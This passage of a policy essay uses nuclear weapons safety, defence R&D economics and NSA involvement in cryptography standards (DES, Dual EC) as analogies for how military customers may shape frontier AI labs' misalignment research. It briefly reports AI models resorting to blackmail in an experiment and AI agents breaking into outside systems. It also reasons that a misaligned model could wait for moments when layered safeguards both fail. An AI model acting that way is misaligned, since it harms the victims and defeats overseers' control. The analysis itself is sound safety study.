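Research money goes mostly to salaries, and training a scientist takes years, so if the government suddenly funds more research, employers may compete for the same people. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, found that much of the extra money went into higher pay, and that conventional estimates of what research funding achieves may therefore be 30% to 50% too high.

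Goolsbee's method was simpler than those of the later studies. He compared the pay of scientists and engineers in American survey data with changes in federal research spending. The economist Paul Romer reports that this spending grew by 11% relative to the economy during the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, and that by Goolsbee's estimates this raised physicists' pay by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. Pay for skilled workers was also rising in the 1980s for other reasons, which might have produced the same pattern. But a general rise should have lifted pay for all engineers, and Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999) reports that Goolsbee found a strong effect for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers but not for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work.

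Defence money could both raise researchers' pay and attract private research, if higher pay absorbs part of the money and new researchers the rest. Moretti and colleagues found that defence money increases private research spending, but spending also rises when a company has to pay the same engineers more. They also looked at employment and wages. In the simple correlations, the number of researchers rose by more than their pay, which would mean that most of the extra spending bought extra research. When they applied their instrumental variable to the international data, the estimates became too imprecise to confirm this.

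Of the effects economists have measured, the rise in researchers' pay could most directly shrink misalignment research, even if no manager changed their priorities. Suppose a misalignment team has $50 million a year for salaries and pays each researcher $1 million, so it can employ 50 people. If security contracts push up pay by 6% and the budget stays the same, it can employ 47. The same would happen at a lab that had never dealt with the government, because it hires from the same pool. Comparing labs with and without defence contracts would therefore miss the effect.

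For now, Pentagon contracts probably have little effect on the salaries of AI researchers in general, because there are only a few of them and the labs' own hiring must move salaries far more. The effect could be larger for engineers with security clearances. Romer points out that immigration has long supplied the United States with highly trained scientists and that it responds to demand. In 1993, 39% of people in the country with a computer science doctorate had been born abroad. But the citizenship rule for clearances mostly closes off that source for classified work, so a lab may have to take cleared people from its other teams.

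### The dispute over postwar physics

Historians have looked for the influence of military money in the choice of research questions, which is harder to measure than spending or pay. Their best-known argument is about American physics after 1945. The military supplied 96% of the funds for academic physics research in 1949 and 98% in 1954, according to figures from the historian Paul Forman cited in Kaiser's *Cold War Classroom* (2020).

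In *Behind Quantum Electronics* (1987), Forman argued that defence funding had turned physics towards applied questions and building instruments and devices. His evidence included funding figures and the history of quantum electronics, the branch of physics that produced the laser. He thought the military was using physicists, even though they believed they were using its money to satisfy their own curiosity.

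Daniel Kevles replied in *Cold war and hot physics* (1990) that physicists had kept aims of their own. He pointed to the range of work that did well under military funding. Quantum electronics and microelectronics had direct uses in national security, but high-energy particle physics, the study of the smallest constituents of matter, flourished too. Kevles still concluded that the military had changed physics, which had become more diverse and, in many areas, had joined the research network that served national security.

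Much of this evidence is compatible, because a field can grow in every branch while its applied branches grow fastest, just as a lab's misalignment team can gain staff while becoming a smaller share of the lab. Forman and Kevles disagreed about how physics would have developed without the military, which neither could observe. When one patron pays for 98% of a field, almost no independent research remains for comparison. Forman's description of the money's effect as "distorting" also assumes that physics would otherwise have followed some natural course. Historians were still arguing over this more than twenty years after the Soviet Union collapsed, according to the online magazine Berfrois.

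Later work has mostly found more varied effects. Heyck and Kaiser (2010), in *Introduction*, a survey of research on Cold War science, conclude that the source and scale of the money did not determine what researchers found. In one of their examples, researchers on a military-funded project interviewed refugees from the Soviet Union and concluded that the Soviet system was more stable and more popular than American leaders wanted to believe. Another example is game theory, which researchers developed to study war and which later became important in peace studies and evolutionary biology.

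These cases are good evidence that a military sponsor need not corrupt results, but weaker evidence that it need not influence which topics researchers study. The refugee project's findings were unwelcome to its sponsors, but they concerned the sponsors' main enemy, which is what the sponsors were paying to learn about. Similarly, a frontier lab could report everything it finds about its models, including what embarrasses a government customer, and still spend most of its time on the customer's questions.

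### How much frontier labs depend on defence money

The physicists Forman studied had almost no source of funding besides the military. The companies in the economic studies had other customers, but defence still paid for a large part of research in the industries closest to the military. No frontier lab depends on defence money to a comparable degree. Anthropic's entire 2025 Pentagon award, if paid in a single year, would equal only about 0.3% of the company's annualized revenue in mid-2026, which was roughly $67 billion.

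| Recipient | Share from defence | Share of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American academic physics, 1954 | 98% | Research funds | Kaiser |
| American industry, 1950s | About 33% | Research funds | Physics Today |
| American aerospace products, 2002 | 31% | Companies' research spending | Calculated from Moretti and colleagues |
| French aerospace, rail and shipbuilding, 1980–2015 | 26% | Companies' research spending | Calculated from Moretti and colleagues |
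| Anthropic, at its pace of mid-2026 | 0.3% | Revenue, if the whole award fell in one year | Calculated from CDAO and Mowshowitz |

The comparison is rough because the older figures are shares of research money and the last is a share of sales. The last figure also covers only one award and leaves out income from intelligence agencies or through other contractors. But the gap is so wide that correcting for these problems would hardly matter. Even if Anthropic's actual defence income had been ten times the award, it would have been 3% of sales, and the company has since lost most of its Pentagon business. The same income would be a higher percentage at a lab with smaller sales.

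At this level of dependence, the economists' estimates don't make sense for AI labs. If a lab spent $10 billion a year of its own money on research and received $50 million from the government, the French estimate implies that a 10% increase in public money, or $5 million, would lead the lab to spend another $119 million of its own. This is implausible, and the estimate shouldn't be applied to such a lab, because it describes firms for which a subsidy was a noticeable part of the research budget.

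So the money alone is unlikely to have changed a large lab's research priorities, but the expectation of future business could. The Air Force awards were worth only about $50,000, yet they helped companies raise venture capital, apparently because they showed investors that a very large customer was interested. Executives at a frontier lab may likewise care less about this year's contract than about becoming a standard supplier to the armed forces. But half of the companies in the Air Force sample had no more than about five employees, and investors in a frontier lab have little need for a Pentagon contract as evidence that its technology is useful.

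Researchers also cannot repeat these studies on AI labs. Moretti and colleagues had about 5,000 observations of industries, and Howell and colleagues studied more than 2,000 companies, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. With so few, one unusual chief executive could create or hide a pattern. The economists did not count safety research separately from other research. An aircraft maker's work on preventing crashes would appear in their data as aerospace research, so the data would not show whether that work had halved after a defence contract.

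## How military customers treated accidents and unauthorised use in aerospace and nuclear weapons

The histories of particular weapons can show whether a military customer neglected accidents, which spending figures can't. Missiles and nuclear bombs need protection from unauthorised use, and they can also explode by accident. The engineers who worked on them recorded what the armed forces asked for, paid for and put off.

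### System safety after the Atlas losses

The Atlas F was an American liquid-fuelled ballistic missile kept in an underground silo. Within 18 months of the fleet of 71 entering service, four missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). The Air Force had typically blamed accidents on pilot error, but it could not do so here because the missiles had no pilots. Much of the trouble arose because each engineer was responsible for the reliability of only one component or subsystem, so problems where the parts met were not noticed in time.

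Aircraft designers had long used an approach called "fly-fix-fly", in which they flew a new type of aircraft until it showed a fault or crashed, then corrected the design. According to *The History of System Safety*, this worked best for low, slow aircraft and was no use for nuclear weapons, which had to be safe the first time. The Air Force made the safety of the whole system a separate job, and in 1969 the Defense Department issued a standard for it, MIL-STD-882. The International System Safety Society's *System Safety Reference Documents* include revisions of the standard from 1993, 2000 and 2012.

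Under the 2012 version, engineers begin by listing hazards, meaning any condition that could lead to death, injury or damage. In a missile silo, one hazard might be a leak of liquid oxygen near the fuel. The engineers rate how severe the result could be, from negligible to catastrophic, and how likely it is, from improbable to frequent. A leak that could destroy the silo and will probably happen at some point in the missile's life counts as a high risk. They then try to reduce the risk in a fixed order of preference: removing the hazard from the design, adding a safety device, adding a warning, and relying on procedures and training. Finally, an official must accept any remaining risk, and greater risks require a more senior official.

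After losing its own missiles, a military customer paid for this general method of finding unintended dangers, which applies whether or not there is an enemy. This counts against the idea that such customers consider only threats from adversaries.

The method also spread to civilian work. NASA built up its own system safety programme after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and it still teaches the subject to its engineers. Research on nuclear weapons accidents had civilian uses too. *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) describes a study of how to move warheads safely, which found that crashes on take-off and landing were the main source of severe accidents. The government stopped shipping its warheads by air, and other researchers later used the study's data to assess transport for civilian nuclear power. Stevens also says that the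 clean room, which chip factories now depend on, came out of a rushed project to build a tiny accident-prevention switch.

### Challenger and the promised flight rate

Schedule pressure can affect how much risk managers accept, even when they have a method for rating risks. On 28 January 1986 a seal failed in one of the Space Shuttle Challenger's boosters, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had struggled to move from preparing single flights to running a regular service. NASA's commitments to customers had turned into a requirement to launch a certain number of flights a year, on time, and the commission thought this "may occasionally have obscured engineering concerns".

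The Defense Department was one of those customers. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* records that after the accident, the department and NASA agreed to divide launches between the Shuttle and expendable rockets. But the commission's finding is about customers in general, including the owners of commercial satellites, and the commission didn't attribute a separate share of the pressure to the military. Challenger's main cargo on its last flight was a NASA communications satellite, so no military payload depended on that launch. The accident is good evidence that promises to customers can weaken attention to safety, but it doesn't show that promises to military customers weaken it more.

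### How the two kinds of protection work

Nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison. Stevens, who worked on the safety of American nuclear weapons for three decades, distinguishes between security, use control and safety. "Security" keeps a weapon out of the wrong hands, "use control" stops someone who has it from setting it off, and "safety" prevents an unintended explosion. In AI, these correspond roughly to securing model weights and protecting against misuse and misalignment, respectively.

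The main device for preventing unauthorised use of nuclear weapons is the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock inside the weapon. It keeps the arming circuit disconnected until someone enters a code, which soldiers receive only when the president authorises use. American officials wanted PALs because they feared that an ally might seize a weapon stationed in Europe, or that somebody might make what a document in the National Security Archive calls "a psychotic attempt to fire one". President Kennedy ordered PALs for every weapon sent to NATO commands, whether for American or allied forces, in *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (White House, June 1962).

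A PAL doesn't protect against a fire that burns through the wiring and sends current past the lock. Engineers at Sandia, the government laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American warheads, developed a system of strong links and weak links to guard against this. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) explains how it works. A barrier keeps electrical energy away from the parts that are essential for a nuclear explosion. Energy can pass through the barrier only at the strong links, which are rugged mechanical switches that close only when they receive a particular pattern, often of 24 steps. Most of them lock if a step is wrong. There are usually two in a row, one that responds to a signal from the crew and one that responds to the conditions of a real flight.

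No barrier can survive every fire, so the designers also put in a weak link, a part that fails early and that the weapon cannot detonate without. One example is a capacitor made of material with a low melting point. In a fuel fire, the capacitor melts before the barrier fails, and the bomb can no longer go off.

The system had to meet a standard that Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, set in March 1968. A typical earlier requirement limited the chance of an accidental nuclear explosion to one in a million, without specifying whether this meant per weapon, per year or for the whole stockpile. Stevens explains why that worried Walske. If it meant per weapon, a stockpile of about 10,000 gave

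10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100

A 1% chance of an accidental nuclear explosion was politically unacceptable. Walske's new standard allowed one chance in a billion over a warhead's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in 100,000 for the whole stockpile. For a warhead in a crash or fire, the limit was one in a million per accident.

Nobody could stage millions of crashes to check this. Instead, tests and analysis gave engineers confidence that a single strong link would fail less than once in 1,000 accidents. Two links that fail independently then give

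1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000

This result assumes that the two switches fail independently. If one fire could defeat both in the same way, the true risk might be closer to one in 1,000. Designers therefore usually gave the two switches different mechanisms.

### Which protection came first

Engineers worked on preventing accidents before they worked on locks against unauthorised use, although Kennedy ordered PALs ten years before Sandia developed strong links. In the earliest bombs, the crew kept the nuclear core apart from the explosives until the aircraft was on its way to the target, so a crash could not cause a nuclear explosion. Weapons with the core sealed inside, which lacked this protection, began to enter service in 1957. Between 1959 and 1961, Sandia fitted warheads bound for Europe with sensing devices that held the arming circuit open until they detected acceleration similar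 to that of a launch.

The PAL grew out of this work. Some nuclear weapons were demolition charges that soldiers would place by hand, so a safety device had no flight to sense. Don Wilkes, a Sandia engineer, had instead invented a switch that closed when it received a series of electrical pulses. Harold Agnew of the Los Alamos laboratory heard about it in 1960 at a routine briefing on safety components. In December he toured NATO bases with members of Congress, who were alarmed at how loosely the United States controlled the weapons there. He realised that the switch could serve as a lock.

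The early devices for preventing accidents mainly guarded against handling mistakes, and designers paid less attention to fires and crashes. They assumed that a short circuit would disable a weapon and that melting solder would break its connections. According to Plummer and Greenwood, some of these assumptions had no technical basis, and a short circuit might have caused further, unpredictable damage.

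Meanwhile, bombers were crashing with nuclear weapons on board. In January 1961 a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two bombs, one of which broke apart on the ground. Stevens writes that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have made this type of bomb safer in such an accident, but the Air Force had not yet installed it. In January 1966 a B-52 collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain. The conventional explosives in two of its bombs went off and scattered radioactive material. Two years later another B-52 crashed near Thule in Greenland, destroying four bombs and contaminating the sea ice with plutonium. Plummer and Greenwood count 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980, none of which caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

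A panel led by the physicist Sidney Drell investigated the stockpile for Congress in 1990. Most of the later dates below come from its report, *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (House Armed Services Committee, 1990).

| Date | Unauthorised use | Accidental explosion | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1959–61 | | Sandia adds sensing devices to warheads for Europe | Stevens |
| 1960 | Agnew learns of the coded switch | | Stevens |
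| January 1961 | | Goldsboro accident | Plummer and Greenwood |
| June 1962 | Kennedy orders PALs for NATO | | The White House |
| January 1966 | | Palomares accident | Plummer and Greenwood |
| January 1968 | | Thule accident | Plummer and Greenwood |
| March 1968 | | Walske sets numerical standards | House Armed Services Committee |
| 1972 | | Sandia develops strong and weak links | House Armed Services Committee |
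| November 1974 | | Fowler letter | Stevens |
| 1977 | | First bomb with the new links enters service | House Armed Services Committee |
| 1984 | | Work begins on modifying older weapons | House Armed Services Committee |
| Start of 1990 | | 52% of weapons have the new links | House Armed Services Committee |

PALs did not reach every weapon quickly either. Kennedy's order covered only the weapons in NATO. Papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* show officials considering a lock for the Minuteman missile in August 1963 and for other systems in July 1964. The Navy's submarine missiles went without PALs throughout the Cold War. The two programmes therefore can't be compared by how much of the stockpile they covered, but PALs clearly started faster. Air Force units had the first PAL kits about seven months after the money became available. Strong links took five years to get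 from the laboratory into a single type of bomb, and it was another seven years before anyone began modifying older bombs.

### Why the locks moved faster

President Kennedy supported PALs. Congress provided an extra $23 million, and in March 1963 the programme received the highest national priority, according to the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963). PALs also made it possible to deploy more weapons, because Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, had stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until there was a plan to install the locks. Strong links offered the armed forces no such benefit, because the older bombs were already on the bombers.

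The armed forces hadn't wanted the locks. Officers resented them, much as they resented devices for preventing accidents, because anything that could keep a bomb from going off by mistake might also keep it from going off in a war. When Sandia's engineers nicknamed their sensing devices "goofproofers", the Air Force replied that it had no personnel who goofed off. Some of the official studies in 1961 concluded that guards and fences were enough without locks. Sandia called the lock a "prescribed action link", but the services insisted on "permissive action link" (PAL). Years later, Marvin Gustavson, a weapons scientist who kept arguing for better locks, was refused clearance to tour NATO bases with a government committee, and officials openly gave his advocacy as the reason.

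So the early preference for protection against unauthorised use came from civilian leaders rather than the military customer. There is less evidence that the military later shared it. Between 1975 and 1977 the Joint Chiefs of Staff reviewed the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons, but concentrated on use control. They left accidental nuclear explosions to a parallel study, which may have been a sensible division of labour. The spread of plutonium was within their remit, but Stevens writes that they did nothing of consequence about it.

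The B61-5, the first bomb with strong links, shows how the Air Force weighed accidents against unauthorised use in practice. Some of these bombs stood on alert in Europe under old F-4 fighters, which lacked the equipment to send the crew's coded signal to one of the strong links in flight. Stevens argued that the ground crew should send the signal when they entered the PAL code, as late as possible before take-off. The Air Force instead bypassed that strong link when it loaded the bomb. The bombs therefore stood on alert in peacetime with one of their two main accident switches out of action, while the PAL still had to be unlocked.

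### Sixteen years from the Fowler letter to the Drell panel

Much of the delay before 1972 occurred because engineers didn't yet know how weapons behaved in a fire or how to make that behaviour predictable. After 1972 they knew both, and further delay was due to priorities.

The laboratory had its own reasons to hold back on safety. In 1967 Tom Brumleve, a Sandia engineer, pointed out in a paper called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety" that far more staff worked on making sure the weapons would explode when wanted than on making sure they wouldn't explode otherwise. Managers recalled the paper and kept one copy on file, but held a safety review a few months later. In February 1974 Sandia's senior managers considered another engineer's plan to modify the older bombs. Opponents argued that it would suggest Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones,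 and that the money would be better spent on challenging research.

The plan's supporters went to the government anyway. On 15 November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a Sandia vice president, wrote to the general in charge of military applications at the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that owned the weapons laboratories. Fowler proposed retiring or modifying seven types of air-delivered weapon and replacing four others over the following ten years. In the meantime, he wanted aircraft to carry these weapons on alert only when national security absolutely required it. Sandia National Laboratories later reprinted the letter among the programme papers in its *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb*.

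Stevens describes the response as mostly delay disguised as demands for detailed studies. Don Cotter, then the Pentagon's senior official for atomic weapons, had promoted both accident devices and PALs while at Sandia, but he reacted angrily when engineers showed him weapon parts that had been through fires and crushing tests. Stevens led much of Sandia's work on accident safety, so he was a participant in the dispute he describes. But outside reviews confirm the delay. A presidential task group in 1985 found it "distressing" that modifications began only in 1984, although the means to improve safety had been known in 1973.

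The Drell panel blamed Cold War priorities. The armed forces wanted the greatest explosive power for the weight and the longest range, and within a limited budget they put new weapons ahead of repairs to old ones. For example, in 1983 officials chose an ordinary explosive for the warhead of the Navy's Trident II missile over one that is very hard to set off by accident but contains only about two-thirds as much energy. The safer explosive would have meant carrying seven warheads instead of eight, losing perhaps 10% of the missile's range, or accepting a somewhat smaller explosion, and officials judged that the ordinary one added little risk on a submarine.

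Since 1960, official policy had called for "maximum safety consistent with operational requirements". Stevens writes that people in the field understood this as clearly favouring safety. The panel saw it as part of a system in which safety was less urgent than performance. The record of the older bombs supports the panel's view, because the policy allowed operational requirements to limit safety but not the reverse.

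The panel also criticised the government's safety reviews. Military officers chaired the groups that assessed each weapon, and most of the members worked for the service that used it, so a finding that displeased their superiors could harm their careers. The panel recommended independent "red teams" to look for dangers that the designers had missed, and wanted a civilian from the Energy Department to chair the government's top nuclear weapons council whenever it discussed safety. It said that the burden of proof should fall on those who claimed a weapon was safe.

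From 1974 on, engineers warned that a runway fire might spread plutonium from the SRAM-A, a nuclear missile that bombers carried on alert, or even set off a nuclear explosion. The Pentagon took the missile off alert in June 1990, after the concerns became public. When the Cold War ended, the government retired many of the older weapons, which accomplished much of what the Fowler letter had asked for. By the mid-1990s, the Los Alamos Study Group's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* described the panel's concerns as mostly resolved. But Plummer and Greenwood reported in 1998 that the oldest weapons still in service had no strong links of the new kind.

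### How far the comparison carries over to AI

This history only partly fits the prediction that a security customer will favour protection against misuse over protection against misalignment. The armed forces disliked both locks and accident switches, and accepted whichever civilian leaders imposed or made a condition of deployment. If the same holds for AI, a military customer may resist a lab's safeguards against misuse as readily as it neglects misalignment. Biddle reported that the Pentagon requested models that rarely refuse, which fits that pattern.

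An accident with a missile or bomb leaves a crater, a wreck or contaminated soil, and investigators can usually work out which part failed, but a misaligned AI model can produce work that looks normal. Sandia could show visitors charred circuit boards to demonstrate that a fire had made the wiring unpredictable. By 1990 it had given its safety briefings to about 5,000 people. Misalignment researchers have demonstrations too, but a sceptical official can reply that the test was artificial, as critics did when models resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's experiment.

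Even the military seems to have acted much faster on dangers that had already caused visible accidents. When missiles blew up in their silos, the Air Force changed its safety management within a few years. Protection against an accidental nuclear explosion, which never happened, took decades. Loss of control over an AI system resembles the nuclear explosion, because it would be catastrophic but the customer has no past case to learn from. Ordinary misbehaviour by AI agents is closer to the missile losses, because it happens often enough to be noticed.

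Military customers also have less reason to pay for preventing accidents when others bear the losses. The Air Force lost its own missiles, aircraft and crews, which gave it a reason to act even if it cared about nobody else. When OpenAI's agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, the victims were the Australian government and Hugging Face, and no American military customer lost anything. The armed forces would have more reason to pay for prevention if a misaligned model damaged their own networks.

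With strong links, engineers could also multiply two small probabilities, because a fire doesn't look for a way around both switches. That reasoning is hard to apply to AI models, since a misaligned model might look for a way around its safeguards. If a lab has two safeguards that each miss one attempt in 1,000, a model that recognises both and waits for a moment when neither works could get through far more often than once in a million attempts. In that respect, misalignment is more like unauthorised use, where an intelligent opponent searches for gaps, so experience with locks may be as useful to misalignment researchers as experience with accidents.

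The weapons laboratories answered to a civilian agency, a protection that frontier labs lack. Plummer and Greenwood explain that this arrangement was meant chiefly to give safety equal standing with performance in war. When Fowler's own colleagues turned down his case, he could take it to that agency, though the modifications still took ten years to begin. A frontier lab's safety staff work for the company that sells the product, and no government department is responsible for funding misalignment research that the military customer doesn't want.

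## What intelligence agencies did to commercial cryptography

The engineers who designed American nuclear weapons could take safety complaints to the civilian agency they answered to. Commercial cryptography also had a civilian agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but NIST relied on the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, for much of the mathematics. NIST, called the National Bureau of Standards until 1988, is part of the US Commerce Department and sets encryption standards for the government's unclassified data. Banks and software companies around the world have adopted many of these standards.

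The NSA, which now also judges whether AI models' hacking skills pass a classified threshold, both protects the American government's communications and intercepts and decodes foreign ones. These two jobs conflict when Americans and foreigners use the same commercial products, because a cipher that protects an Ohio bank from criminals also stops the NSA from reading a foreign ministry's messages. The NSA could therefore gain from a weak encryption standard, whereas the Air Force, though slow to fit accident switches to its bombs, gained nothing when a bomb burned.

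### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM for a way to encrypt the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, describes how a thief could tap the line, record the message that authorised a payment, and resend it until the machine was empty. At about the same time, the National Bureau of Standards was looking for a cipher for government data. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, few people in business or universities knew anything about encryption, so the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate the candidates. IBM's entry became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

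DES encrypts data with a secret 56-bit key. The simplest attack is to try every key, of which there are 2⁵⁶, or about 72 quadrillion. IBM had first proposed a 64-bit key, according to the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten in the NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) confirms that the NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient". Felten knows of no technical reason for the reduction, since a 64-bit version would have run just as fast.

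Shortening the key from 64 bits to 56 made the search 256 times shorter, because each bit doubles the number of possible keys. At a workshop in 1976, one scientist predicted that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try every DES key within a day. The same machine would have needed more than eight months to try every 64-bit key. Only a government was likely to build one, so the shorter key would help codebreaking agencies long before it helped thieves.

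NSA officials had disagreed about whether to help with a public cipher at all. Some thought securing American communications was more important than reading foreign ones, and the 56-bit key was a compromise. The agency's defenders can also point out that most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted thought DES would be strong enough for five to ten years. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) quotes Richard George, a former member of one of the evaluation teams, who said that the agency wanted the cipher to be as strong as possible and that nobody expected it to last so long. In 1997, volunteers pooled their computers and read a DES message by trying keys, which Interhack's *What DESCHALL Means* says nobody had done in public before. The government did not adopt a replacement until 2001.

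### An attack that IBM and the NSA kept secret

A cipher can also fail because of its internal design, however long its key is. In 1991 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a method called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, and follows the difference through the cipher's 16 rounds. Each round mixes the same part of the key into both messages, so the key cancels out of the difference. The difference then passes through the S-boxes, which are tables that replace six bits with four. If a certain difference going in often produces a certain difference coming out, the attacker can predict a path through the whole cipher. Pairs of messages that follow this path reveal bits of the key.

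IBM's team had known about this method by 1974, Coppersmith revealed twenty years later, and had designed the S-boxes to resist it. He calculates how well they do so for the attacker's best path, in which the difference enters three S-boxes in every second round and disappears in between. The chance that a pair of messages stays on this path for two rounds is

7/32 × 4/32 × 5/32 = 35/8192, or about 1 in 234

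Biham and Shamir's attack needs the path to hold for 12 rounds, so the chance for each pair is

(35/8192)⁶, or about 1 in 160 trillion

An attacker would therefore have to get the target machine to encrypt something like 160 trillion chosen messages, which is hopeless in practice.

It is less clear how much of this strength came from the NSA. Felten credits the agency with improving the S-boxes, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found that the NSA had only "indirectly assisted". Coppersmith, who helped design the S-boxes, describes the work as IBM's, with technical advice from the NSA. But the agency knew about the attack before the standard came out and approved a cipher that resisted it, when hardly anyone outside the agency could have noticed a weaker one. The Secure Hash Algorithm, which computes a short fingerprint of a file, is a better example of the NSA's help. The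 agency corrected the first version without saying publicly what was wrong with it. In 1998 two French cryptographers published an attack that worked on the original but not on the corrected version.

After discussions with the NSA, IBM kept its design rules for DES secret. Publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis and reduced the United States' lead in codebreaking. Many cryptographers took the secrecy as a sign that the NSA had put in a back door, a hidden weakness that it alone could use. The Senate committee cleared the agency of tampering in 1978, but the full study was classified, so outsiders could not verify the finding. They could not properly check the S-boxes until the 1990s, when they found them strong. They had been right all along about the short key, because anyone could read its length in the published standard.

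The secrecy may have harmed other cipher designers more than it harmed users of DES. The Japanese telephone company NTT designed a cipher called FEAL, and between 1988 and 1990 outside cryptographers attacked versions of it with forms of the method that IBM had known since 1974. If IBM had published the method, NTT might have designed a stronger cipher. A frontier lab could do similar harm if it discovered during classified work that some training technique makes models deceptive and kept the finding secret, because other labs would go on using the technique.

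The NSA also gained some say over academic research. The National Science Foundation, which funds American universities, agreed to let the NSA review cryptography grant proposals because it thought no one else in government was competent to. In 1977 an NSA employee warned a professional society that publishing some papers might break export rules. The Senate committee concluded that he had acted on his own and that the agency had not blocked any grants, though the committee thought the vague rules discouraged creative work. In those years, university researchers nevertheless invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never met communicate secretly and is now the basis of secure internet connections.

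### A standard with a possible hidden key

Encryption keys must be unpredictable, so computers make them with random-number generators. A typical generator starts from a secret number, called its state, and repeatedly computes an output and a new state. Anyone who learns the state can calculate every later output, including the keys.

The generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, or Dual EC, uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, P and Q. Multiplying a point by a whole number gives another point on the curve. This is easy to do, but working out the number from the two points is practically impossible. If the state is s, then in simplified form

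output = s × Q

next state = s × P

Someone who sees the output can't work back to s. But suppose that whoever chose the points also knows a number d for which P = d × Q. That person can multiply the output by d:

d × (s × Q) = s × P

Anyone who knows d, the number that relates the Dual EC generator's two points, can use one complete output to compute the generator's next state and every later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but an attacker can recover them with at most 65,536 guesses. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) calls d a "skeleton key". Such a number always exists for points like these, so the generator is safe only if nobody knows it. The NSA supplied both the generator and the points.

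| Date | Warning | What followed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2004 | John Kelsey, a NIST cryptographer, asks where Q came from | A colleague replies that the NSA rejected a more open way of choosing Q and that he may not discuss it publicly | Bernstein and colleagues |
| 2005 | Researchers point out the possible back door to the drafting committee | NIST adds a way to generate other points, but certified products must use the NSA's | NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology |
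| March and May 2006 | Academics in Norway and the Netherlands show that the output is not quite random | NIST publishes the standard in June with the fault still in it | Bernstein and colleagues |
| August 2007 | Two Microsoft researchers describe the possible back door at a public conference | NIST keeps the generator, saying it has no evidence that anyone has the key | Bernstein and colleagues |
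| September 2013 | Newspapers report on NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden | Within days, NIST advises against using the generator | NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology |

The fault that the academics found in 2006 was a slight bias, which made some outputs more likely than others. NIST could have removed it by discarding more bits from each output, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said this was unnecessary, and NIST accepted that.

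Dozens of products on NIST's certified list included Dual EC, although most cryptographers assumed after the 2007 warning that nobody would use it. It was thousands of times slower than the alternatives, Bernstein and colleagues note, and the security writer Bruce Schneier had told Wired readers to avoid it. Dual EC was also the default generator in BSAFE, a widely sold software library from RSA Security. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million in a deal that made it the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly adopted a flawed generator.

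Richard George, the NSA evaluator who defended DES, told a conference in 2014 that the agency had wanted Dual EC in the standard for its own use and expected everyone else to reject it as slow and ugly. His account does not explain the reported payment. One of the leaked documents describes a programme to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems". Felten thinks it highly likely that the NSA built in a back door. However, nobody has published the number d, and Project Bullrun, a website run by researchers who study Dual EC, does not try to settle the question.

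Researchers have shown that such a back door would work. They replaced the standard points with points whose key they knew, then attacked secure web connections. A cluster of 16 processors broke into one version of BSAFE in about two seconds, and most of the other products they tested took between one and about three hours.

People other than its maker can also use a back door. In 2015 the network equipment maker Juniper disclosed unauthorised code in its firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC with Juniper's own value of Q. Outside researchers found that intruders had replaced that value with another, which would let whoever held the matching key read customers' traffic.

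### Why NIST deferred to the NSA

FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that NIST withdrew its support for Dual EC in April 2014. A panel of outside experts examined what had gone wrong. Nobody on NIST's staff specialised in elliptic curves, the mathematics behind the generator. In one draft, Kelsey asked for help with a passage on the generator's security and admitted that he was "really blowing smoke here". NIST staff told the panel they had asked themselves whether they thought the generator had a back door, when they should have asked whether to standardise a generator that could have one.

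The panel also looked at NIST's formal relationship with the NSA, which NIST is required by law to consult. Under a 1989 agreement, either agency could take an unresolved dispute to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce after 60 days, and NIST could not act until the dispute was settled. Felten thought this might have amounted to a veto, which a 2010 agreement appears to have removed. The NIST Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, hold open competitions where appropriate, and be able to reject the NSA's advice. In *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*, Kelsey (2015) promised that future standards would name their NSA co-authors, but thought procedural changes mostly insufficient without more expertise and a different culture.

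Frontier labs usually know more about their models than any agency does, so they have less reason to defer on misalignment. They know less than agencies do about nuclear weapons and foreign spies, and may therefore have to accept an agency's judgement of which of those dangers matter, much as NIST accepted the NSA's points.

### Crypto AG

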